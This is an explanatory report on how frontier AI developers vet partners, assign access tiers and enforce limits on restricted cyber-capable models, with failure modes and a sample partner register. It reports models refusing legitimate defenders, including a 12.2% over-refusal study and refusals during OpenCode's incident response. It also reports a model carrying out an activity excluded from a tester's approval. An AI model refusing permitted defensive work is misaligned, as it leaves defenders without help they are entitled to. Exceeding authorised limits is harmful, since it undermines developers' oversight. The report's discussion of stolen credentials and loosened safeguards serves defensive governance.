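# How a frontier AI developer can audit and enforce access limits when dozens of partner organisations share a restricted model

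## What a restricted model programme is and how its limits can fail

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that only approved organisations or people may use. Each approved organisation, or partner, reaches the model over a network and never holds its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The partner also accepts access limits on who may use the model, for which work, on which systems, through which accounts and for how long. Anthropic and OpenAI built such programmes during 2026, mainly for cybersecurity. Both now have to hold many partners to those limits, although the users, the computers and much of the evidence are the partners' own.

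### Why a developer withholds a model and still shares it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model had also written many exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, without human steering. Anthropic wanted the maintainers of critical software to find and fix such flaws before attackers gained access to similarly capable models.

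In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) thought the caution was warranted, though he granted that a company has a commercial interest in calling its product dangerous. He pointed to the maintainers of Linux and the download tool curl, who were suddenly receiving many good AI-written security reports. He also cited Anthropic's own comparison of how often its models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

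Dual-use work, such as writing an exploit to test a fix, serves defenders and attackers alike. The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), could come from a programmer about to patch the code or from an attacker about to break in. If the developer took the simpler route of releasing the model to everyone behind a filter, a filter strict enough to stop the attacker would often stop the programmer too. With an access programme, the developer also knows who is asking and what they have agreed to do, and can loosen the filter for them.

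A restricted model can be much more permissive than the general one. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks and other advanced work. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only approved users can reach, completed 95.0%. Both companies reserve this looser behaviour for defensive use, which roughly means security work meant to protect systems that the user owns or has permission to test. People disagree about exactly where the boundary is.

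By late 2026, a restricted model is sometimes a public model with fewer safeguards rather than a separate model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public Claude Fable 5.2 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but the public version has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Partners mainly gain the ability to use the model without those blocks, as would anyone who stole a partner's account.

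These measures help only for a limited time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In remarks reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag by four to six months. Once an equally capable open model exists, an attacker has little reason to steal a partner's account. So enforcement matters most before comparable models are available, and that period begins again with each stronger model.

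### What the network connection lets the developer do

When an engineer at a partner organisation asks the model to examine some code, the engineer's software sends the request with a credential, which is a password, key, token or device that proves to the service who is asking. The service checks the credential, passes the text through automated monitors, computes the reply on machines that the developer or a cloud provider runs, and normally keeps a record. The developer can intervene at any of these steps.

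OpenAI has restricted access by quietly changing which model answers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. With its later Astra model, OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that it rates as higher risk. The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* allow Anthropic to narrow or withdraw a partner's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic can also cut off everybody, as it did temporarily with Mythos 5 in 2026 after a US government directive. None of these measures would work if a partner had downloaded the weights, because the partner could run its copy anywhere and nobody could recall it.

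The developer can see the credential, text, time and volume of requests, but not who is at the keyboard, whether the code really belongs to the partner, or where the answer goes next. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them, so the record does not include the text either. OpenAI conceded in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request when customers come through a third-party platform. Anthropic has the same difficulty with Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which does not yet support human review of flags, the alerts that automated monitoring raises when some use may break the rules. Anthropic's programme depends on that review, so it limits who can join through Bedrock.

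### How the two programmes grew

OpenAI moved first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations could seek more permissive models by invitation.

Project Glasswing followed on 7 April with a much smaller group. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later said the initial group had roughly 50 organisations. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic's service or through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

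A week later OpenAI announced that it would extend Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added access tiers, levels of approval that determine which models a partner may use and which safeguards the developer relaxes. OpenAI called its principle "democratized access" and wanted to use objective checks, such as identity verification, to decide who gets in. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted his remark with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout. The two approaches differed in degree, since OpenAI also released its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

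Both programmes then widened. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more Glasswing organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI introduced Daybreak, a wider programme for defenders, in May, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. In August it split Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red. By September thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to cover Mythos models in three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the most privileged one.

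As of late 2026, Trusted Access for Cyber is part of Daybreak, and Glasswing's members are part of a larger verification scheme. Anthropic also runs a separate verification programme for life scientists. The two companies' approaches have become more similar. Anthropic began with about 50 hand-picked organisations and now takes applications from individual researchers, while OpenAI started with broad access but keeps its GPT-6 Cyber model for organisations that have passed a further approval on top of the Red tier. Anthropic's programme page does not give a membership total to compare with OpenAI's 2,000.

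How a developer can enforce limits depends on how many partners it has. It can probably know 50 partners individually, including the name of each security lead. It will struggle to do that with 200, and with 2,000 it has to rely on automated checks and partners' self-reports.

### What a misused model could do

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the best current measure of the stakes in its results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, single sign-on, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection on its machines. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started with a network connection but no login credentials for the company's systems, and its only goal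 was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's simulated network in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security reported that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. In the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an easier AISI network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

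AISI listed many caveats, including that no human defenders watched the network, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and a router error let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first. Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

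AISI also ran the models with their safeguards disabled. This caveat is less reassuring for an access programme, because partners apply specifically for loosened safeguards. OpenAI keeps some protections in place for Daybreak Red organisations but reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a person misusing a Red account would face conditions closer to AISI's tests than an ordinary customer does.

### Five ways the limits fail

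An outsider may get hold of a partner's credential. Requests made with a stolen key look the same to the developer as the partner's own, at least until their pattern changes, and any safeguards the developer has relaxed for that partner are also relaxed for the thief. People without approval gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer can provide much of the defence itself because it controls access to the model. OpenAI, for instance, checks requests for GPT-6 Cyber against a list of permitted network addresses.

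An approved user can use a valid account for work outside the agreed purpose. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two versions of its model to try an exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with ordinary trusted access offered a safe check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack workflow. Such requests are hard to police because whether one is a legitimate test or a crime depends on who owns the address and whether the owner agreed, and the conversation may not include either fact. OpenAI's policy treats dual-use activity "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, but to apply it, someone has to see the partner's authorisation for the test.

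Access can also pass through a partner to a contractor or a customer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore separate internal use (work on the partner's own systems) from external use (work for the partner's customers or inside a product it sells). Anthropic allows only internal use by default and requires a separate approval for each outside service. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and the risk is much lower when a customer receives only a finished output such as a patch. OpenAI forbids resale and third-party access under Daybreak, but a separate partner programme lets companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and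 reveals new cyber model* explains. When access passes through a partner, the developer may have no agreement with the contractor or customer who receives it. The developer can ask the partner to accept a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges the partner to impose the same duties on its contractors or customers.

A partner may not apply the controls it claims to have. Much of the vetting relies on attestation, a partner's formal statement that a control is in place, which the developer may or may not check. Applicants for Anthropic's middle tier attest, among other things, that they use organisation-controlled devices and run background checks. Anthropic can confirm some settings from its own side, and its console keeps a workspace inactive until those settings meet the tier's requirements. It can't confirm background checks this way. It would need an audit, in which the developer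 or an independent party checks evidence that a control exists and works. Controls can fail without any dishonesty, for example when a firm writes a sound policy and one busy team later stops following it.

The last failure involves people who leave. A former employee may keep a working account or key, and the developer will usually not hear of the resignation unless the partner reports it. Offboarding, which means removing a person's access and recovering materials when they leave a job or project, can close the account but cannot erase what the person learned, including any unfixed flaws the model found. Anthropic treated that kind of knowledge as dangerous in April, when it withheld the details of many unpatched flaws and published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let it show later what it had known. Partners have found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic says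 checking and patching are the bottleneck, so some partner staff presumably know of flaws that are still open. Both companies' programme pages explain how to give people access but include no instructions for when someone leaves.

### Preventing, detecting and proving a breach

If a tester at an approved security firm uses the model to attack a stranger's server, prevention means the attempt fails because the model refuses or the tester's computer cannot reach outside addresses. Detection means somebody learns of the attempt, perhaps from a flag or a complaint by the server's owner. Proof is more demanding, because the developer has to show the partner's management, or a court, that a particular person did a particular thing and that it was outside the limits. This requires the prompt and reply, a link from the account or key to a named individual, and the document listing which systems the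 tester was allowed to test. The developer normally has only the prompt and reply, and the partner has the rest.

A developer can succeed at one of these tasks and still fail at the others. Under zero data retention, a monitor can still block a request as it passes, but the developer may have no text to show anyone afterwards. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Mythos models by default, which helps when a breach is discovered quickly. If the server's owner complains after six weeks, the developer's copy may be gone unless the developer had already saved it separately.

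The balance of controls also differs from one failure to another. Prevention is the main defence against stolen credentials. It helps far less against an approved user with a bad purpose, because the programme exists to lift the blocks for approved users, so the developer has to rely on detection. When someone leaves a partner organisation, what they remember produces no network traffic for the developer to block or log, so the developer depends on the contract and on whatever the former employer can prove.

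## Choosing partners and deciding how much access each gets

The best time for a developer to collect the names and documents it would need after a breach is before it grants access, when the applicant still has a strong reason to provide them. Anthropic and OpenAI both put applicants through a series of checks but accept some of the answers without verifying them.

### From application to approval

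The developer first checks that the organisation exists. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, companies applying to Daybreak fill in an intake form, and then Persona, an identity-checking company, emails them to request a "Know Your Business" check of the kind that banks run on corporate customers. This step exposes invented companies but does not stop a real company with bad intentions. It also records which legal entity accepted the terms, which the developer will need to know if it ever has to enforce them.

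Anybody can look up a real company's registration number, so the developer also has to check that the applicant is authorised to act for the company. Anthropic accepts an application only from an owner or administrator of the organisation's account, who should use an email address at the organisation's domain. If the organisation reaches the model through a cloud provider, the applicant runs a command in the cloud account to prove they have administrator rights. OpenAI lets any employee start an application, but an enterprise administrator has to approve and submit it. Administrator rights show that someone controls an account, but not that they have authority to commit the company to a contract. Anthropic asks for the name and title of a company officer only later, when a partner wants to serve customers.

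OpenAI may next ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the security tasks it wants to do. It then runs internal "eligibility and suitability checks", whose criteria it describes only broadly. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last factor has little to do with trustworthiness and favours applicants whose fixes reach many other people, such as the maintainer of a widely used library. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee admission.

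The developer then assigns a tier and ties the approval to particular people and a particular account. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic lets a partner add only people on the team named in the application. Its approval also covers only one account. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer Console account as two organisations, so a company with both has to apply for each. OpenAI's confirmation identifies the approved models, the people who may use them and the workspace or project they may use them in. In most cases, an administrator has to switch on the new access before an organisation's users get it.

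### Three tiers at Anthropic, two and a half at OpenAI

OpenAI's extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber works like a third tier above Blue and Red, so it has its own row in the table.

| Level | Who may apply | What the developer asks for | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, attested security controls | Target of two days |
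| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations with Enterprise or API accounts | All of that, plus proof of a security programme and testing team, or of standing as a testing firm | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations with Enterprise or API accounts | Authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access blocks | No target; the US government takes part |
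| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity check and hardware security key for individuals; intake form and business check for companies | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and enterprises | A separate eligibility decision, with no published list of qualifying documents | None stated |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations already in Red | Approval for this model and a verified security setup | None stated |

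Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower tiers look similar but provide different access. Anthropic offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier and varies how much the safeguards allow. An independent researcher with Defense Access therefore gets Anthropic's strongest restricted model for defensive tasks. OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards, and a Blue user who picks GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as an ordinary customer.

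At OpenAI, the choice between Blue and Red matters far more than admission to Blue. In the company's August test, Red's specialised model completed 95.0% of advanced requests, while Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. These results suggest that a reviewer makes a large mistake by wrongly admitting someone to Red but a fairly small one by wrongly admitting them to Blue. The test is weak evidence, though, about code review and malware analysis, which Blue is meant to help with.

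OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The extra approval may be temporary, since *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI would start with a select group and extend the model to all Red customers over the following weeks. Google has a comparable programme, Fairwind, through which vetted defenders can use Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails.

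Anthropic publishes much more about its requirements for Red Team Access, which depend on the applicant. An in-house red team, made up of employees who attack their own company's systems to test them, must show that the company has a security programme. It can do so with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type II report, the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme at least a year old. The team must also give its name, leader and rough headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply one piece of evidence of its skill, such as members' certifications or a redacted test report.

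A penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission, needs only one proof in its own name, which can be a testing accreditation such as CREST, full membership of the incident-response forum FIRST, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent redacted contract, report or client reference.

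If an applicant falls short of the tier it applied for, Anthropic grants any lower tier it qualifies for while the review continues. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. OpenAI may offer an individual another attempt at verification, but says its support staff cannot override a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

### What the certificates prove

An outside certification body issues an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate after auditing how an organisation identifies information security risks, chooses controls and corrects failures. The certificate has a stated scope, which might be the whole company or a single data centre. If the red team works from a laboratory outside that scope, the certificate is not evidence that the place where they will use the model is secure.

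A SOC 2 Type II report gives more detail. An independent accountant tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period, usually several months, and lists the exceptions. These might show, for instance, that the company was slow to close the accounts of people who had left, which could let former staff keep using a restricted model. But the report covers only the system the company chose to have examined, typically the service it sells, and a past period when the company may not have had the model.

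CREST, a not-for-profit body for the security-testing industry, accredits firms after assessing how they run tests, protect clients' data and manage their staff. Of the four kinds of evidence, this accreditation is the most relevant to the work in question, because a properly run test begins with written permission from the system's owner. But it covers a firm's usual methods, so it can't show that a tester had permission for a particular server they asked the model to attack.

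The CVE credit is the weakest of the four. It shows that a person or firm found a real flaw and was named when it was published. The finder might have no policies, no colleagues and no client who has ever authorised their work. AI has also made the credit easier to earn. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a robotics executive and security hobbyist, used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had once found a bug. In two hours the model found a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu servers. Justicz already had some skill, but a credit is weaker evidence of experience when a model does most of the searching. Under Anthropic's published rules, a testing firm with one recent credit may still be excused from all the documents that a small firm without one must produce, though Anthropic warns that matching a category does not guarantee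 approval.

The documents still make a fake application harder, since an impostor would need years of history in somebody else's records. A CREST member also has an accreditation to lose if it misbehaves. To make the evidence more reliable, Anthropic asks for links it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page, and requires the name on the evidence to match the applicant. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

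The redacted test report may be the most informative item on Anthropic's list, although it looks the least official. It shows a reviewer how the team described its permission to test, where it stopped and what it did with the flaws it found. The applicant will send its best report, so a developer could ask for a list of the past year's engagements, with clients' names removed, and choose which report to see.

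### Few partners or many

Anthropic kept Glasswing small at first to give the maintainers of critical software a head start. A small group also means there are fewer accounts to steal and lets the developer examine each member closely. Anthropic still takes this approach with Specialized Access, reviewing every organisation in depth with the US government.

OpenAI argued in August that attackers would soon run largely automated attacks and that defenders everywhere needed the models first. It acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own misbehaviour, but judged the benefit to defenders worth the risk. Its position depends on how good the checks on users are, and in May it said it expected access to broaden as identity verification, limits on approved use and misuse monitoring improved.

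The security researcher Joshua Saxe goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), arguing that developers should make strong cyber capabilities widely available in closed models and rely on monitoring and rapid response. He reasons that defenders outnumber attackers and can check software before releasing it. He also thinks serious attackers will avoid a monitored service and instead use open-weight models with the safety training removed.

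This argument is persuasive for ordinary defensive work, where open models are only months behind, but less so for the strongest models, because during those months a restricted model can do things an attacker cannot get elsewhere. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that monitoring doesn't deter everyone.

The objection to close vetting is that it helps organisations that already have money and staff. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that large vendors should have a head start, but points out that their products depend on open-source projects with no comparable defence budget. The maintainers of those projects must deal with a flood of AI-found bugs without the best tools.

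Both developers have partly addressed this. A maintainer can now join Defense Access or Daybreak Blue as an individual. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also supports Patch the Planet, an initiative that helps maintainers handle flaws found by AI. Through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites maintainers, nonprofits and critical-infrastructure organisations to seek subsidised access, but does not guarantee it. Money remains an obstacle, as Justicz told Fernholz that he had spent about $5,000 of his own on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. The upper tiers also stay closed to individuals, apart from some exceptions at OpenAI that nobody can apply for.

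Delay can hurt a small defender as much as refusal. In 2026, attackers broke into the open-source coding platform OpenCode and obtained its keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google services. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which retells an Axios report, co-founder Dax Raad said the attack continued for two days without a break. AI models helped the team investigate at first, but began refusing when it uploaded suspicious code. OpenCode had to get special access through OpenAI's programme to continue. Anthropic's target for reviewing a Defense Access application is also two days, so a team that applied when such an attack began might hear back only as it ended. Neither company's admission pages describe an emergency route, so a small team is better off applying before it has an incident.

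Standard checks also make mistakes in both directions. Justicz told Fernholz that he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join Blue. OpenAI has since required hardware security keys for individual accounts, which make accounts harder to steal but give OpenAI no more information about their owners' purposes. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher at a large company says OpenAI rejected their individual application even though the Persona identity check had succeeded. Anthropic's programme had verified the researcher instantly, but OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Another user reports in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they lost Blue access a day after receiving it. OpenAI has acknowledged that a technical error in its verification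 process led it to remove some individual Blue accounts, but it hasn't said how many. Two forum posts can't establish an error rate, but they do show that wrongly rejected people can do little when the checks are automatic and nobody can review the result.

On balance, the case for wide admission is strongest in the lower tiers, where many safeguards remain and wrongly excluding a maintainer could leave a widely used program unprotected. In Red, Red Team Access and above, a single bad admission can do much more damage, and there are few enough applicants for a person to read each file. Both companies use roughly this arrangement, but neither gives people in the lower tiers a quick appeal to a human reviewer.

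### Three applicants and one register entry

Suppose a bank, a four-person penetration-testing firm, and a programmer who maintains a file-compression library in her spare time all apply to both developers.

The bank has 40 security staff, eight of whom form an in-house red team. Under Anthropic's access tiers, the 32 analysts belong in Defense Access and the eight testers in Red Team Access. The bank can support this with its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, details of the team and a redacted test report. If it counts as a critical-infrastructure operator, it also needs to provide its listing in the sector's registry. Specialized Access would be wrong for the bank because, although Anthropic names interbank transfer systems as a possible target for that tier, a bank that only sends payments through such a system has no authority to attack it. If the bank hires outside testers, their firm has to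 apply for itself.

OpenAI would probably put the analysts in Blue and the testers in Red. The bank should take care when assigning them to workspaces, because OpenAI's rules allow Blue users in a Red-approved workspace reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra, which Blue users elsewhere do not get. Putting everyone in one workspace would therefore give the analysts more access than their own tier does.

The testing firm, Harrow Lane Testing, has no CREST accreditation or CVE credit, but it can take Anthropic's small-firm route to Red Team Access because it is three years old, two of its testers hold the OSCP (a practical hacking qualification), and a client will vouch for it. That approval covers only internal use, and nearly all of the firm's work is for clients. Before using the model for a client, it must also register its service as a managed service, which means its own staff operate the model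 and the client sees only reviewed results. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in about a week. OpenAI would send the firm to its partner programme. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved partners can use Blue or Red in customer engagements, but the partner it quotes is Accenture, a large consulting firm, and a firm of four can't count on being accepted.

The maintainer fits Defense Access and Blue, and as an individual she can't apply for more. Anthropic will ask for her identity documents and a description of her work. It could also confirm her role in a minute by asking her to publish a one-time code in the library's repository, though its instructions don't mention this check.

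Once the developer has chosen partners and set their access, it needs a partner register that records who holds which access and why. Neither company describes its internal record on its programme pages, so the entry below is a proposal, based mostly on what Anthropic already collects in its application.

| Field | Entry for Harrow Lane Testing, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal entity | Harrow Lane Testing Ltd; company number; registered March 2023; reviewer matched it to the official company register on 3 November |
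| Applicant | Operations director and account administrator; identity verified 3 November |
| Account | One Console organisation and one workspace, with their ID numbers; no linked cloud accounts |
| Tier | Defense Access from 4 November; Red Team Access from 27 November |
| Permitted use | Internal only; managed-service application received 30 November, no decision yet |
| Approved team | Four named people: the team leader and three testers |
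| Evidence checked | Two OSCP certificates, confirmed with the issuer; client reference from June 2026, confirmed by telephone |
| Attested, not checked | Background checks, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls |
| Data retention | Standard; no exemption |
| Contacts | Security lead for urgent questions, a deputy, and the director who accepted the terms |
| Decision | Names of two reviewers; reason: small firm with verifiable testers and recent authorised work |
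| Review again | June 2027, or sooner if the leader departs, the firm changes owner or it gains approval for client work |

The two evidence rows matter most. If a reviewer records "background checks: yes", a colleague reading the entry a year later will assume that someone saw proof. Putting the claim in its own row shows an auditor where to start checking. The permitted-use row protects the firm as well as the developer. If a flag in December shows the model probing a client's server, an analyst can see that Harrow Lane had no approval for client work yet. If the same flag comes in February, after approval, the analyst knows to ask for the client's written permission.

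## Agreeing what counts as defensive use across different security cultures

The partner register can show whether Harrow Lane may work for clients, but not whether a particular piece of work was defensive. The developer and the partner need to agree beforehand on what counts as defensive. They may start with quite different ideas, because a bank, a testing firm and a volunteer maintainer have each learned to handle risk in a different kind of workplace.

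### One exploit, three uses

In December 2025 the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw in its server software. OpenAI later used the flaw to show how its access levels differ. When OpenAI asked for an exploit based on the public notice, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote a vulnerable test server, a working exploit and instructions for running both. OpenAI presented this as a defensive task because a company that has installed a fix wants to confirm that the attack no longer works.

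A penetration tester could run a file against a client's website with permission, and a criminal could run the same file against a stranger's. The prompt might also be the same, and only the target and its owner's consent would differ.

Anthropic drew the same conclusion about penetration testing and exploit development when it published the categories behind the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5. It wrote that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. It also admitted that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it blocks for everyone, such as evading detection software. Partners therefore cannot tell whether a use is defensive from the technique alone.

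### Activity, ownership, permission and intent

Anthropic and OpenAI both judge a request by the type of activity, who owns the target, whether the work was authorised beforehand, and the stated intent. A request that meets three of these criteria can still break the rules by failing the fourth.

On activity, Anthropic prohibits the following in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
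- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

Anthropic lists no exception for owners, so a bank should not assume that it may knock its own website offline. Whether any other use is allowed depends on the access tier. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds exploit development, authorised penetration testing and adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a known attacker. Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure need Specialized Access. An analyst's request for a full attack tool may therefore fall outside their tier even if its purpose is entirely defensive.

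Partners can easily apply the wrong list. Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 are much stricter than the six bans because they govern a model that anybody can use. Anthropic aimed to block all malware development, detection evasion and covert control channels, and, for now, penetration testing and exploit development. It placed scanning public systems in a lower-risk group that it often allows, and treated secure coding, patching, log analysis and reverse-engineering malware as benign. Yet a red team that imitates a real attacker usually has to evade detection, and Red Team Access covers that kind of exercise. Anthropic's programme page does not show how the items on the two lists correspond, so a cautious partner could forbid work that its tier allows, while a bolder one could assume that anything missing from the six bans is allowed.

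OpenAI also considers how much of the work the model does alone. In its July 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it said ordinary users may get help finding flaws in code when a human leads the search. It restricted long, autonomous vulnerability research and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. The same activity can therefore become unacceptable when a user automates it and runs it at scale.

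A ban also does not guarantee that the model will refuse. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security tester Helton (2026) describes joining Anthropic's verification programme in April and receiving approval for dual-use work with certain activities excluded. Claude Opus 4.7 then carried out one of the excluded activities anyway. This is one person's experience with a model that Anthropic has since replaced, but partners should still tell their staff that excluded activities remain prohibited even when the model will carry them out.

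OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems, accounts, networks and data that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. Different organisations can meet these conditions for the same system. A hospital may operate a scanner that the manufacturer owns and that sends its images to a cloud company's servers. The hospital's security team can reasonably examine the scanner's settings, but an attack on the image store would reach the cloud company's servers.

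Permission has to come from the right person and at the right time. Anthropic, for example, requires an in-house red team to get approval before it runs tests. Permission also has limits, such as dates, addresses and methods, and exceeding them can count as cyber abuse under the definition that Daybreak users must accept. OpenAI defines cyber abuse as "the compromise of the integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system", and includes dual-use activity if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond the authorisation they have. A tester with a valid letter who strays onto a server outside its scope has therefore committed abuse, even if they meant no harm.

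Government agencies complicate this test because their permission to enter a system may come from a statute or a court instead of the system's owner. OpenAI's general usage rules require the company's review and approval for national security or intelligence purposes. An agency with the legal power to enter a system may therefore still not be allowed to use the model to do so.

A stated plan to extort someone is enough reason for the developer to refuse a request, but a claim to be a defender proves very little, since anyone can make it. Older models seem to overcorrect for this by refusing legitimate defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% overall,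 including 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest.

To check whether the gap arose because students mentioned authorisation mainly when making riskier requests, Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation and ran the same tasks again. Refusals fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves had apparently made the models more likely to refuse. Current restricted models may behave quite differently, but the finding is a good reason to keep proof of permission in a document that a person can check instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt.

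Harmless-looking requests can also mislead reviewers. In an account of a Korean-language malware operation, OpenAI described requests for ordinary debugging, cryptography and browser development that would have been legitimate from most users but not from this group, whose accounts it disabled. Reviewers often have to judge intent from a series of requests and from who made them.

A partner's reviewer can save time by first checking whether the activity is on the banned list, since no document can make a banned activity acceptable. The reviewer then checks who owns and operates the target, who approved the work and within what limits, and whether the user's tier covers it. Last, the reviewer considers intent by looking for anything in the conversation that contradicts the paperwork.

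### The limits of a completion rate

OpenAI's August test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model completes advanced security requests, not whether it shows good judgement. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, and Sol with Daybreak Blue 2.0%. Blue removes the filters around Sol but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, so nearly all the resistance to these requests came from Sol itself rather than its filters. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of requests in the test.

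One of OpenAI's published examples is a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password-store prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Of the four configurations OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A company investigator might need such a tool to examine a company-owned laptop, but a thief might want it for a stolen one. The request includes no information about a laptop, its owner or permission to examine it, so nobody could tell from the request alone whether the model should have helped.

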